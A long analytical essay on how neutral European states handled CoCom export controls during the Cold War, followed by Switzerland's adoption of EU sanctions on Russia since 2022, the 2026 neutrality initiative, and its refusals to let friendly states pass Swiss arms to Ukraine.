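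The Swiss had another reason to keep the trade going, which was to collect compensation for Swiss property that communist governments in Eastern Europe had nationalised. Switzerland did this by holding back part of what its importers paid for eastern goods. Under a 1949 agreement with Poland, it was to deduct 3 percent from payments for most goods and 6 to 18 percent from payments for coal, until Swiss owners had received 53.5 million francs. The negotiators expected this to take 13 years, but Swiss purchases of Polish coal fell quickly, and Poland did not finish paying until the mid-1970s.

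In July 1951, during the talks with the Americans, the business federation's spokesman, Heinrich Homberger, told his colleagues that the compensation would stop if the eastern trade stopped, although one might sometimes wonder what that trade was still worth. He also thought that Switzerland might one day be glad to have these markets again.

Czechoslovakia paid more compensation to Sweden and Switzerland than to any other country. Enderle-Burcel and colleagues take this as a sign of how important the neutrals were to it commercially. Sweden mattered because Czech steelworks had been built around its high-quality iron ore since Habsburg times. Czechoslovak officials complained that the Swedes exploited this by raising their demands every year, which Sweden could do because it was still willing to sell the ore.

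### Denmark inside, Sweden outside

Denmark joined CoCom and Sweden did not, yet Denmark may have had more freedom. The economic historian Birgit Karlsson, whom Jensen-Eriksen quotes, concludes that Denmark kept a relatively independent trade policy despite its formal membership, while Sweden made extensive concessions even though it was formally independent.

CoCom's procedures help explain this. The committee's decisions had to be unanimous, so a Danish delegate could hold up a proposal that would hurt Danish exporters, and small members could join forces to block American initiatives. Sweden, which had no vote, learned about the committee's internal discussions from the Danes and Norwegians and negotiated with the Americans alone. The licensing policy that American officials drafted in 1951 was also gentler on members than on Switzerland.

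Members could also get something in return for agreeing. In 1984 the European members accepted restrictions on telecommunications exports to the East only after the United States promised to liberalise them in 1988, and it had to keep that promise.

An outsider, by contrast, had to keep proving to the Americans that they could trust it. It could end up stricter than the members, as Sweden had been with Polish buyers of its ball bearings.

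In 1951 the Danes on CoCom resisted attempts to put pressure on Sweden and Switzerland, and they and the Norwegians opposed restrictions on Western trade with Finland. The neutrals did less to help one another. Sweden even told CoCom about its own exports of strategic goods to Finland. Jensen-Eriksen thinks a common front would have strengthened the neutrals' position, and points to the negotiations that led to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe in 1975, where neutral and non-aligned states did act as a group. He also suspects that the neutrals found the idea of forming a bloc strange because they were so keen to stay out of blocs.

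Denmark's advantage depended on belonging to CoCom, which Sweden was unwilling to join. Membership would have meant openly taking part in one side's embargo, and the Swedish government cared more about the form of its policy than about its content. The comparison suggests only that staying out left Sweden with less influence over what it had to withhold.

### Finland's access to both sides

Finland gained more than any other neutral. In the early Cold War, communist countries bought between a fifth and a quarter of its exports, and the trade was especially profitable. The Finns made no agreement with the Americans, but an American screening committee in Helsinki monitored shipments from the United States, and Finnish officials and industrialists quietly helped prevent the re-export of Western goods to the Soviet Union. But they refused to stop selling the Soviets strategic goods made in Finland,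 such as tankers and copper. This dispute mostly faded when CoCom took many of the goods off its lists in 1954 and 1958.

Finland's payment system made it easier to treat Western and Finnish goods differently. The Soviet Union paid in clearing rubles, which could not be converted into other currencies, while Finnish companies had to pay for Western parts in hard currency. Exporting a machine full of American components to the Soviet Union therefore hurt Finland's balance of payments. Officials already checked how much of each export was Finnish, and could use this check to stop embargoed goods without mentioning CoCom.

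Western governments also had reason to be lenient, because they feared that strict controls would damage the Finnish economy, strengthen the local communists and push the country towards the Eastern bloc. They still limited Finland's own purchases to what it needed for normal peacetime use and mostly refused to sell it munitions. Finland's access to the West was good but incomplete, and the country owed much of that access to its long border with the Soviet Union, which made it both vulnerable and worth keeping out of the Eastern bloc.

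By 1981 Finland was the fifth-largest exporter of high technology to the Soviet Union, behind West Germany, Japan, France and Italy, as Jensen-Eriksen (2019) reports in *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*. Its sales grew even as the Reagan administration tightened the embargo. Stankövsky's figures imply that they rose from about $94 million in 1980 to about $210 million in 1986, and from 5.5 to 12.7 percent of the OECD total. Sweden's share fell from 2.2 to 1 percent over the same years.

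Nokia, then a conglomerate, was probably the leading Western supplier of telecommunications equipment to the Soviet Union. It limited the number of American components in the equipment it sold there. Its head, Kari Kairamo, took care to stay on good terms with both sides, organising hunting trips and other social events with Viktor Vladimirov, a senior KGB officer in Helsinki, and with American officials including Richard Perle of the Pentagon. The Americans wanted to be sure that Nokia would not pass on their technology, and the Soviets wanted to be sure that its equipment would not give Western powers access to their internal communications. Nokia sold its DX200 telephone exchange to the Soviet Union before it sold it to Western countries, so the eastern trade helped it develop a product for the West.

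In the mid-1980s the Americans repeatedly told the Finns that no substantial amounts of technology were leaking through Finland, but pressed them to tighten controls anyway. In 1984 Perle linked the sale of night sights for Finnish anti-tank missiles to Finland's re-exports. He later explained that American and European companies would hardly accept the new restrictions if communist buyers could turn to countries outside CoCom. This argument applied as much to Finnish technology as to American technology passing through Finland.

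### How far own-origin goods were safe

Neutral governments had very little control over products that depended on American technology, as Sweden had found with the Viggen and the Gripen. If people in a neutral country ignored a refusal, as Datasaab's technicians did, the country risked losing access to the next generation of technology as well.

The neutrals had more freedom to sell goods they produced themselves. Finland sold tankers and copper throughout the 1950s, and Switzerland kept licensing exports of its own listed products to the East, within limits. But the Americans could still press a neutral to give up such sales by withholding other things it needed, as they had shown in 1951. The best test of this freedom came in the 1980s, when the Finnish conglomerate Rauma-Repola built two submersibles for the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

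The craft were to dive to six kilometres, deep enough to reach most of the ocean floor. Rauma-Repola needed some Western components but could avoid those on CoCom's lists. It told the CIA's officers in Helsinki about the project soon after the Soviets first approached it in 1983, and held about a dozen meetings with them between 1984 and 1986. The Americans raised no objection. The company planned to use cast steel, which was much cheaper than the usual titanium, and the Americans implied that it would not withstand the pressure. The company signed the contract in May 1985.

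The US government changed its mind in February 1986, having realised that the two submersibles might work. American experts warned that the Soviet Union could use them to cut Western communications cables or remove the equipment that tracked Soviet submarines. Vice President George Bush wrote to President Mauno Koivisto that the contract threatened "global security". Koivisto replied that he would prevent the re-export of embargoed Western technology but would not break the contract or ban the sale of Finnish technology to the Soviet Union. The American ambassador then told him that Washington had stopped processing export licences for Finland until the matter was settled, which threatened every Finnish company waiting for American parts.

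The Americans eventually let Rauma-Repola deliver both submersibles, on condition that it reduced their performance, delayed delivery and accepted no further orders. The company built no more, despite enquiries from various parts of the world. Its chief executive, Tauno Matomäki, believed it had lost a potentially major business. Finland thus kept its right to sell its own technology, but Rauma-Repola could no longer exercise that right.

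The understanding that the two governments reached in June 1987 formally preserved the distinction between Western and Finnish technology. Finnish officials described its letters and agreed minutes as not legally binding but just as significant in practice as a binding agreement. Finland would control re-exports of Western technology. For technology developed in Finland, the government promised only "information and consultations". But the Confederation of Finnish Industries would screen applications and alert the American embassy as early as possible to potential exports of goods at CoCom's level, including Finnish ones. In return Finland received section 5(k) status, which Switzerland was the only country outside CoCom to have received before. The Swedes complained to Washington that they had been left behind.

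Formal independence from CoCom helped two Finnish businessmen who had been convicted of treason for selling the Soviet Union computers and other high technology bought in the West. In 1991 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's rules, and the men only had to pay fines for breaking Finnish export regulations.

The protected category also shrank as technology changed. A ship or a load of copper could be almost entirely Finnish, but by the 1980s few advanced electronic products were free of American components or know-how. The goods a neutral could most safely call its own were increasingly those nobody wanted to embargo. Nokia designed around American parts, and the Swiss treated a machine as Swiss if it contained few enough of them, a rule the Americans never accepted.

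### A failed test or a path through the Iron Curtain

Jensen-Eriksen judges that the neutrals failed the test that CoCom set them. He borrows the idea from the scholar Harto Hakovirta, who held that a state's choices in dilemmas are the best guide to its real policy. In the 1950s all these countries helped the Western alliance limit strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. Enderle-Burcel and colleagues see the neutrals as having opened the way to economic and technological contacts with the East and made the Iron Curtain more permeable.

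The two sides rely on different evidence. Jensen-Eriksen used American, British, Swedish and Finnish archives and CoCom's own files in Paris, which record what officials conceded in private. These files are mainly about strategic goods, so they contain little about the much larger trade that nobody tried to stop. The case for the path-breakers rests on trade statistics and on studies of individual countries, several of them written from the perspective of the planned economies. Much of that trade was in ordinary goods such as coal and iron ore. Sweden could refuse to sell Poland ball bearings and still buy Polish coal, so both accounts can be true of the same government in the same year.

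Jensen-Eriksen's test was also nearly impossible for a neutral to pass because, by his own account, selling embargoed goods helped the Soviet Union undermine the embargo and withholding them helped the West weaken the Soviet Union. His stronger evidence is that the neutrals hid what they were doing, which suggests that they themselves thought it was hard to reconcile with their declared policy. The weakness on the path-breakers' side is that its statistics show that neutral countries traded with the East, but not how much of this trade was due to their neutrality. The Austrian figures from before 1955 suggest that some of it would have existed anyway.

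The historians also differ on Finland. Enderle-Burcel and colleagues wrote that the United States does not seem to have put strong pressure on the Finnish government to reduce its trade with the East. But Jensen-Eriksen later reported, citing President Koivisto's memoirs, that Washington stopped processing licences for the whole country over two submersibles. The earlier judgement may still hold for Finnish trade in general, since the Americans wanted to control particular technologies, and Finland's high-technology sales to the Soviet Union were rising at the time.

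## How Switzerland came to apply EU sanctions on Russia

During the Cold War, Switzerland restricted its eastern trade through an oral promise and through rules that did not mention CoCom. In 2022 it took sides much more openly. On 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the Swiss government decided only to stop Russia from using Switzerland to get around the European Union's sanctions. Four days later Ignazio Cassis, then president and foreign minister, publicly announced that Switzerland would adopt those sanctions itself.

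### From Rhodesia to Crimea

That first decision followed earlier Swiss practice. In December 1966 the UN Security Council ordered an embargo on Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. Switzerland, which did not belong to the UN, maintained that a neutral state could not submit to such an order. Instead, it limited its trade with Rhodesia to the usual level, a policy known as *courant normal*.

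In August 1990 the Federal Council stopped applying this formula to UN sanctions. It applied the embargo on Iraq one day after the Security Council ordered it, although Switzerland did not join the UN until 2002. A neutral state can fairly easily defend sanctions that nearly every government supports, because it is not choosing between two camps. EU sanctions are harder to defend in this way, but Switzerland has adopted most of them since 1998. The FDFA lists Iran, North Korea and Russia before 2022 as the cases in which Switzerland adopted only some of the measures or only prevented evasion.

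The Embargo Act, which parliament passed in March 2002, gave Switzerland a permanent legal basis for its practice of adopting sanctions imposed by others. The Federal Council may apply sanctions of the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) or Switzerland's main trading partners, provided they serve to uphold international law. In practice, the main trading partner is the EU. The government may decline to follow the EU, but the act does not provide for sanctions that Switzerland devises alone.

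Switzerland had avoided judging the Soviet Union when it applied restrictions under the 1982 foreign trade law, but when it uses the Embargo Act, it is enforcing a judgement that the target has broken international law.

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 gave the government grounds to use the act. The trade lawyer Reich (2022) recounts that the Federal Council condemned the annexation as a violation of international law but decided only to prevent circumvention of the EU's sanctions. Cassis later said neutrality had been the reason. Switzerland also chaired the OSCE in 2014 and was trying to mediate.

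The 2014 rules restricted new business but left most existing business alone. A Russian businessman on the EU's list with 10 million francs in a Zurich bank could have gone on using the money, while a bank in Frankfurt would have had to freeze it. If another listed businessman had wanted to open his first account in Zurich, the bank would have had to turn him away. Switzerland required a licence for certain loans and securities involving listed Russian companies rather than banning them, according to Baker McKenzie's *Switzerland imposes sanctions on Russia*. It prohibited imports, exports and investment only for Crimea itself. The approach resembled *courant normal*, since it let existing dealings continue but did not let Switzerland replace the markets that the EU had closed.

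The government also widened its ban on exports of military equipment, as the Kyiv Post's *Switzerland imposes additional limitations on arms exports to Russia, Ukraine* reported. It applied the same restrictions to Ukraine as to Russia, which had taken Ukrainian territory.

### Thursday to Monday

On 21 February 2022 Russia recognised the separatist territories of Donetsk and Luhansk in eastern Ukraine as independent states. The EU adopted its first package of new sanctions on 23 February. The same day, the Swiss government condemned the recognition but promised only to examine the EU's measures and to prevent their circumvention, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Eastern Ukraine* (2022). Reich expected the government to do little more than extend the Crimea rules to the two territories.

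Russia invaded the next morning, a Thursday. Cassis told journalists in Bern that "neutrality does not mean indifference", but the measures he announced still followed the 2014 model. Revill and Koltrowitz reported for Reuters that the government would add the EU's sanctions to the existing ordinance "in the form of anti-circumvention measures" and tighten some financial rules. Swiss banks could not start new business with people on the EU's list, but they did not have to freeze those people's existing assets. On Friday the economics department extended the Swiss list, while the EU adopted a second and much broader package.

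The government had reasons to hesitate. Swissinfo's *Switzerland faces pressure to toughen sanctions on Russia* mentions the risk to Swiss diplomacy and the many Swiss-based commodity companies with Russian interests. But relations with the EU were already very poor because talks on a framework agreement had ended the year before, and Switzerland was due to host a conference on Ukraine's reforms in Lugano that summer.

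Swissinfo's *Swiss government sanctions u-turn* reports that Swiss and foreign newspapers criticised the decision not to freeze Russian accounts. On Saturday, between 10,000 and 20,000 people demonstrated in Bern against the invasion, according to Swissinfo's *Ukraine*, and many called for sanctions. On Sunday, Cassis said it was "very probable" that Switzerland would follow the EU.

The Federal Council held an extraordinary meeting on Monday and adopted both EU packages. The revised ordinance took effect at six that evening. Switzerland froze the assets of 363 people, including President Putin, and four companies, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland backs full EU sanctions against Russia* (2022). The ban on doing business with people on the sanctions list, which had applied only to banks and other financial intermediaries, now applied to everyone. Switzerland also closed its airspace to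 Russian aircraft and barred five oligarchs from entering the country.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022) calls Russia's attack "the deciding factor" in the government's change of position. The attack explains why the policy differed from that of 2014, but not why it changed between Thursday and Monday, since the invasion had already begun when Cassis first spoke. He said the government had needed time to examine the consequences. He also denied that the EU had pressured Switzerland or that waiting had been a mistake, according to The Local's *Switzerland to impose sanctions on Russia* (2022).

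The denial is not very convincing. Reuters' *Neutral Swiss adopt EU sanctions against Russia in break with past* (2022) describes growing pressure to side with the West, and in 2026 the broadcaster's correspondents still attributed the change to international pressure. But no evidence has emerged of anything like the American refusal to license Swiss purchases in 1951. What foreign governments wanted also had much more support within Switzerland than it had then. Most of the main Swiss parties favoured tough sanctions, and only the right-wing People's Party warned that the country could lose its neutral status. The EU may not have needed to threaten Switzerland, since it bought about half of the country's exports and Swiss citizens were demonstrating for sanctions.

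### The goods measures of 4 March

The decision of 28 February covered trade as well as finance, but the government needed four more days to write the trade rules. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022), a statement of 4 March, sets them out. Switzerland banned the export of all dual-use goods to Russia, regardless of who would use them or for what. It also banned the export of goods that could contribute to Russia's military and technological strength or to its defence and security sector. Companies could no longer provide technical assistance, brokering or financing for any of these goods.

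For a Swiss machine-tool maker, the ban on technical assistance could matter as much as the ban on exports. A machine it had sold to a Russian factory in 2019 had already left Switzerland, but the maker could no longer send a technician to repair it. The rules for aviation and space technology likewise covered insurance, repairs and inspections. Switzerland also banned certain exports to the Russian oil sector.

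The statement has one sentence on how these bans fitted with neutrality law. In it, Switzerland promised to treat both belligerents equally when dual-use goods or strategic components were meant for an army or other military use. Switzerland therefore had to refuse Ukraine some of the same goods.

Switzerland treated the Russian and Ukrainian armies alike, as its reading of the law required, but treated the two civilian economies differently, which it regarded as a matter of policy. For example, neither a Russian nor a Ukrainian missile plant could buy a controlled Swiss machine tool, because both were military users. A Russian maker of car parts could not buy it either, since the ban covered every user in Russia, but a Ukrainian maker of car parts could still apply for an ordinary export licence.

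This division is not entirely consistent. Governments ban dual-use exports to all users in Russia largely because they expect civilian buyers to pass goods on to the army. If that justifies blocking a sale to a Russian car-parts factory, the Ukrainian factory's machine might help an army too. A strict reader of the Hague rules could object that Switzerland was favouring one side in goods with a military use. The government could answer that it decides by the declared user, and that goods are not known to be diverted through Ukraine to its enemies or any other foreign army. But the machine could still end up making parts for Ukrainian drones.

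Later that year, the Federal Council conceded that much judgement is involved. Its report to parliament on neutrality, *Clarté et orientation de la politique de neutralité* (2022), explains that the meaning of "goods usable for military purposes" can vary greatly from one conflict to another, and that officials must know the belligerents' needs in detail to apply it. The rules are few and more than a century old, and only a handful of states develop them through practice.

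On 16 March Switzerland adopted an extended EU list of sanctioned people and companies. On 25 March it adopted further restrictions on goods and services, which the Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022), published that day, describes as keeping the country in line with the EU's measures of 9 and 15 March.

### Why the government thought this was neutral

Switzerland's Federal Department of Foreign Affairs described two tests that the sanctions had to pass. The first, under the law of neutrality, was that Switzerland must not favour a belligerent militarily, and the ministry found that the EU's packages met this condition. The second, under neutrality policy, was whether other states would still believe that Switzerland was neutral. The government concluded that they would, because Russia had so grossly violated the basic norms of international law.

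The second test is odd because it concerns Russia's conduct, while the credibility of Swiss neutrality depends on what other governments think of Switzerland. Even if everyone agreed that the invasion was illegal, Russia could still doubt the neutrality of a country enforcing sanctions imposed by Russia's enemies. Russia soon put Switzerland on its list of "unfriendly" countries.

The ministry also had to explain what had changed since 2014, when, in its own words, Russia had "already violated international law". It answered that in 2014 Russia had shown itself willing to seek a political solution, and that a process for negotiations existed. In 2022 the aggression went much further. This difference of degree is reasonable, but it makes neutrality a weaker explanation for Switzerland's restraint in 2014, because the same neutrality permitted full sanctions eight years later.

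Cassis argued more boldly on 28 February that "playing into the hands of an aggressor is not neutral". On this view, a country that keeps trading normally with the attacker is helping it. The argument has some force, particularly for a financial centre where the attacker's elite keeps its money. But it would also have applied to Crimea, and it implies that *courant normal*, which the Swiss had long presented as the neutral course, is partisan.

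Most Swiss saw no need to choose between neutrality and sanctions. In ETH Zurich's annual survey at the beginning of 2022, 97 percent of respondents wanted to keep neutrality. When the university asked again in May and June, after the government had adopted the sanctions, 89 percent still did.

### What Switzerland left out

The government has kept the right to decide on each package separately and has declined a few measures. In March 2022 it did not join the EU's ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. It regarded the outlets as propaganda tools but thought that answering false statements with facts would be more effective than banning them. In October 2024, when it adopted most of the EU's 14th package, it left out a rule that companies must do their best to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions. This omission mattered more in practice because Switzerland is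 a centre of the commodity trade and many traders operate through foreign subsidiaries.

These exceptions are small compared with what Switzerland accepted, and the government has argued against making many more. According to The Swiss Times' *Federal Council rejects fundamental adjustments to the sanctions regime*, it said that sanctions by Switzerland alone would have little effect and that deviating from the EU's rules would encourage evasion. The Embargo Act lets the government decide each time whether to adopt EU sanctions, but by its own reasoning, adopting them is usually the only sensible choice.

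### Pressure over frozen assets

After Switzerland adopted the sanctions, its partners pressed it to do more. In March 2023 the American ambassador, Scott Miller, said that Switzerland could freeze another 50 to 100 billion francs. In April the ambassadors of the G7 countries and the EU wrote to the Federal Council, urging Switzerland to join the Russian Elites, Proxies and Oligarchs task force, through which their governments coordinated the search for hidden assets. They also worried that Swiss lawyers and trustees could help sanctioned Russians hide what they owned. At the time, some of the same governments were also pressing Switzerland to let them send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

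The Swiss replied that their officials already worked with the task force at a technical level and that the country did not need to become a member. They added that they could freeze only the property of people on the sanctions list. This second point was a good answer to the ambassador's estimate. The Swiss Bankers Association estimated in 2022 that Swiss banks might hold 150 to 200 billion francs for Russian clients, but most of those clients were not under sanctions. The point was weaker as an answer to the complaint about lawyers and trustees, because assets held through a front do not appear under a listed person's name.

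Switzerland's refusal to join the task force recalls the 1980s, when Swiss officials checked goods at American request but turned down "prior consultations" because they saw them as a step towards CoCom membership. In both cases the Swiss cooperated in practice but stayed out of the formal body. But this time they had already publicly adopted EU sanctions, so staying out could do little to persuade Russia that they were impartial.

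Switzerland had frozen 8.5 billion francs in private Russian assets by June 2026, up from 7.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Стоимость заблокированных в Швейцарии российских активов превысила $10 млрд* (Сухоруков, 2026). The head of sanctions at the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) gave the same figure, about $10.2 billion, at a legal conference in Geneva on 24 November, according to BlackSeaNews' *Обсяг заморожених у Швейцарії російських активів зріс*. The owners still own the assets but cannot use or sell them. A SECO spokesman told the Russian agency RIA Novosti in August that there was no legal basis for confiscating lawfully acquired private assets or those of the Russian central bank, according to *Швейцария заявила об отсутствии оснований для изъятия российских активов* (Infox.ru, 2026).

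### Alignment in late 2026

Switzerland still follows EU sanctions closely, though with some delay. The Federal Council adopted the EU's 20th sanctions package on 19 August 2026. By then, about 2,790 people, companies and organisations were subject to the asset freeze, according to Südostschweiz's *Schweiz schliesst sich 20. Sanktionspaket gegen Russland an* (2026).

With that package, Switzerland used the EU's "anti-circumvention tool" for the first time, banning the export of certain sensitive goods to Kyrgyzstan to prevent their diversion to Russia. It also required contracts for the sale of tankers to third countries to forbid the tankers' transfer to Russia. The United States had demanded controls of this kind from Switzerland and Austria in the 1980s, when it suspected that goods were reaching the Soviet bloc through them.

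The EU adopted its 21st sanctions package on 23 July, and Switzerland followed about fifteen weeks later, on 4 November. Switzerland tightened export controls on 41 companies, banned dealings with 33 Russian banks and extended its export bans to more goods used in Russia's drones and aerospace industry, according to 24 Канал's *Санкції проти Росії* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *November 6, 2026* (2026) includes a notice from the Swiss financial regulator on the new limits on Russian ownership of Swiss cryptocurrency companies.

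Switzerland also follows the EU in lifting sanctions. In November it removed the businessmen Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman from its list after the EU had done so (Карпенко 2026, *Швейцария присоединилась к 21-му пакету антироссийских санкций ЕС*, Russian state television). For a Russian company, EU decisions are therefore a better guide than Swiss ones to whether a Swiss supplier will still be able to deliver next year.

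### The neutrality initiative

The group Pro Suisse and members of the People's Party wanted to end this practice through the popular initiative of 2026. In a war, the initiative would have allowed Switzerland to apply only UN sanctions and measures against circumvention, which would in effect have made the position of 24 February 2022 permanent. It would also have barred Switzerland from cooperating with a military alliance unless it was under attack or about to be, and required it to use its neutrality to mediate, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026).

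Supporters argued that Switzerland had moved too close to the EU and NATO, according to Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026). Their best argument was that a neutral country is useful to both sides in a conflict only if both can predict how it will behave, which they cannot do if its government weighs its interests afresh each time. In 2022 the Swiss position changed within four days. A constitutional rule would have been much harder to overturn, because the government could have told foreign governments that it had no power to do what they asked. The exception for circumvention would have kept Switzerland from becoming an easy way around the EU's rules. Supporters could also cite the FDFA's admission in 2022 that the country had little room to mediate in the war, although the ministry attributed this to the scale of Russia's aggression.

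The government's strongest argument was that such a rule would restrict Switzerland without making it safer. The law of neutrality does not forbid economic sanctions, so voters would have added a restriction that no treaty required. Measures against circumvention would not have affected money already in Swiss banks, even if its owners were financing an illegal war. Neighbouring countries, which take much of Switzerland's trade, might then have retaliated or trusted it less. A constitution also could not guarantee that Russia would consider Switzerland neutral. Finally, it would have been late to start military cooperation with partners once an attack was imminent.

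The choice was about which risk to accept. The initiative would have given the disfavoured side in a war more assurance about Swiss conduct, while current practice lets Switzerland stay on good terms with the countries it depends on. Supporters were right that a neutral state is easier to pressure when its government has discretion. But their rule also left a gap, because a government under pressure could have interpreted "measures to prevent circumvention" broadly.

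After every canton rejected the initiative on 27 September 2026, Cassis insisted that voters had not rejected neutrality itself. Most Swiss newspapers took the result as support for the government's approach, according to Xinhua, and *Le Temps* called it a setback for Christoph Blocher, a former minister and the initiative's best-known supporter. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* concludes that voters accept that the government can adapt neutrality, but adds that many doubted the motives of the initiative's backers. Because the initiative covered both sanctions and military cooperation, it is unclear from the result how many voters would have accepted a ban on sanctions alone.

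### Austria and Raiffeisen

According to the Swiss government's 2022 report, Austria is the only other country in Europe with permanent neutrality recognised under international law. Unlike Switzerland, Austria did not have to decide in February 2022 whether to apply EU sanctions, because it has belonged to the EU since 1995 and EU sanctions regulations apply directly in every member state. Once the ban on dual-use exports to Russia took effect, a machine maker in Linz had to obey it without any vote in Vienna. When it joined the EU, Austria added an article to its constitution that lets it take part in the EU's common foreign policy, including economic sanctions.

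In return, Austria has a vote on each package, because EU sanctions need every member's agreement. In December 2023 it held up the 12th package until Ukraine suspended its listing of an Austrian bank, Raiffeisen Bank International, as an "international sponsor of war". Switzerland can leave out a measure it dislikes, but it has no say in what the EU proposes and could not have obtained this modest concession.

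Raiffeisen was the largest Western bank still operating in Russia, and its Russian subsidiary earned about half of the group's profit in 2023. EU law did not require it to leave. The United States applied pressure through secondary sanctions, penalties that a state threatens against foreign firms for dealing with a target it has sanctioned. In December 2023 President Biden authorised such penalties against foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. A bank cut off from the American financial system could no longer make ordinary dollar payments, and few international banks could survive that for long.

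At the time, Raiffeisen was planning a deal to get some of its trapped profits out of Russia. Its Russian subsidiary was to buy shares in the Austrian construction company Strabag, worth about 1.5 billion euros, from a company that American officials linked to the sanctioned oligarch Oleg Deripaska. On 6 May 2024 the deputy secretary of the US Treasury, Wally Adeyemo, warned the bank in a letter that it could lose access to the American financial system because of its Russian business. Two days later Raiffeisen dropped the deal.

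The American threat was probably decisive for the Strabag deal, given the timing. Its effect on the bank's wider retreat is harder to isolate, because the European Central Bank, which supervises Raiffeisen, was also demanding that it shrink its Russian business. Russian courts also made leaving difficult. In September 2024 one blocked the sale of the subsidiary, and in January 2025 another ordered the subsidiary to pay about 2 billion euros in damages over the Strabag shares.

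The Americans had dealt with the Swedish ball-bearing maker SKF in much the same way during the Korean War, when the company offered to give up its eastern business because it feared a blacklist. The United States did not need the neutral government to change its laws in either case. Raiffeisen could have lost its access to dollars even if it had obeyed every Austrian and European rule.

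## When Swiss neutrality blocked deliveries to friendly states

The governments that wanted Switzerland to cut its trade with Russia also wanted Swiss-made weapons to reach Ukraine. Switzerland agreed to the sanctions within four days of the invasion but refused to release the weapons, even though most of them already belonged to friendly governments.

### The re-export promise

A foreign government that bought Swiss war materiel (weapons, ammunition and other military equipment) had to sign a non-re-export declaration, promising not to pass the goods on without Swiss consent. Journal21's *Verunglücktes Kriegsmaterialgesetz* (2026) explains that the law obliged the Federal Council to demand this promise. The requirement worked much like American re-export control in the Cold War, except that Switzerland was now the supplier setting the conditions.

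Germany had to ask Bern if it wanted to give Ukraine ammunition it had bought from a Swiss factory years earlier. Swiss officials applied the same rules to such a request as to a direct export from the factory to Ukraine. Under Article 22a of the War Materiel Act, they could not license exports to a country involved in an armed conflict, even if that country had been attacked.

The law of neutrality was a separate obstacle, so repealing Article 22a would still not have released the ammunition. Under Hague Convention V, a neutral government that restricts private arms sales must restrict them for both sides. Switzerland would not allow arms to go to Russia, so it could not allow them to go to Ukraine either. In its 2025 dispatch to parliament, *Botschaft zur Änderung des Kriegsmaterialgesetzes*, the Federal Council acknowledges that the War Materiel Act is stricter than neutrality law, because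 it bans sales that neutrality law would allow if both sides were treated equally.

According to the dispatch, the duty of equal treatment has an exception. If the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on one belligerent, Switzerland could let private companies supply the other, as far as Swiss law allowed. But Russia could veto an embargo on itself and so keep in force the rule that prevented Switzerland from arming Ukraine.

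It is less certain whether the Hague rules cover resales. They were written for exports from the neutral country and contain no provision on what a customer later does with the goods. One could argue that the exporter would have been Germany, which was not neutral. The Swiss government could reply that giving or refusing consent was its own decision, and that consenting for Ukraine but not for Russia would be the unequal restriction that the convention forbids. Both readings are defensible, and the Swiss government chose the stricter one.

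### Ammunition, armoured vehicles and tanks

In the spring of 2022 Germany promised Ukraine Gepards, tracked anti-aircraft vehicles with two 35-millimetre guns. It asked Switzerland for permission to send about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition with them, enough to fill about eighteen Gepards once at about 680 rounds each. Switzerland refused that spring and again in November, after Germany asked again. It also refused to let Denmark send Ukraine 22 Swiss-made Piranha III armoured vehicles.

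The next dispute concerned 96 old Leopard 1 tanks, which Switzerland had neither made nor used. Ruag, a defence company owned by the Swiss state, had bought them from Italy and left them in storage there. In 2023 it applied to sell them to the German arms maker Rheinmetall, which would have repaired them for Ukraine. The Federal Council refused on 28 June, saying the sale would violate the War Materiel Act and require a change in neutrality policy. The case for refusing was stronger than with the ammunition, because neutrality law forbids a state to supply belligerents from its own stocks, although it is debatable whether a state-owned company's stocks count.

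That year Switzerland also agreed to sell 25 surplus Leopard 2 tanks back to Germany, on condition that they did not go to Ukraine. The deal still helped Ukraine indirectly, because Germany and its allies could use the tanks to replace ones they had given away.

Complete Swiss cartridges could not go to Ukraine, but Swiss parts for foreign weapons came under a much looser rule. According to the Bundesrat, Switzerland generally lets its companies supply parts to arms makers in partner states, even if the finished weapon may end up in a country at war, as long as the parts make up less than 50 percent of the product's manufacturing value. For example, if a German company built an air-defence gun for 1,000,000 francs with Swiss parts worth 400,000 francs, it could send the gun to Ukraine without asking the Swiss. Parts worth 600,000 francs would exceed the limit.

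The dispatch justifies this by noting that neutrality law has no rules for international supply chains. The law also has no rules for a customer's resales, yet the Swiss government interpreted the lack of rules permissively for parts and restrictively for finished goods. The practical reason is probably that a foreign arms maker can hardly build a weapon around Swiss parts if Switzerland may later forbid the weapon's sale.

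### What the refusals cost

In February 2023 Germany ordered 300,000 rounds of Gepard ammunition from Rheinmetall, which set up new production at Unterlüß in Lower Saxony. The order was about 24 times as large as the stock the Swiss had refused to release, so Germany would have needed the new plant even if the Swiss had consented. But the refusals gave Germany a good reason to put the plant on German soil.

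Rheinmetall lost little, because it also owns the Zurich successor to the company that originally made the Gepard's guns and ammunition. Journal21 notes that foreign groups own most of the Swiss arms industry. These groups can respond to Swiss restrictions by expanding their factories elsewhere, which hurts Swiss workers and the Swiss army's suppliers more than the owners.

Germany and other European governments also said they would hardly be able to buy Swiss war materiel in future. The threat was credible, since a defence ministry buys ammunition for wars it cannot foresee and may want to share it with an ally. Carrying it out would have been lawful and required no sanctions. The Germans only had to choose another supplier, whereas the Americans in 1951 had to withhold goods that Swiss industry needed.

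The export figures only weakly support the claim that buyers did so. Swiss exports of war materiel rose from about 743 million francs in 2021 to a record 955 million in 2022, then fell to 697 million in 2023 and 665 million in 2024. Qatar accounted for about 213 million francs of the 2022 total, around the time it hosted the football World Cup. The end of those deliveries could explain as much as four fifths of the fall in 2023. Arms contracts also take years to fulfil, so most deliveries in 2023 probably filled orders placed before the refusals.

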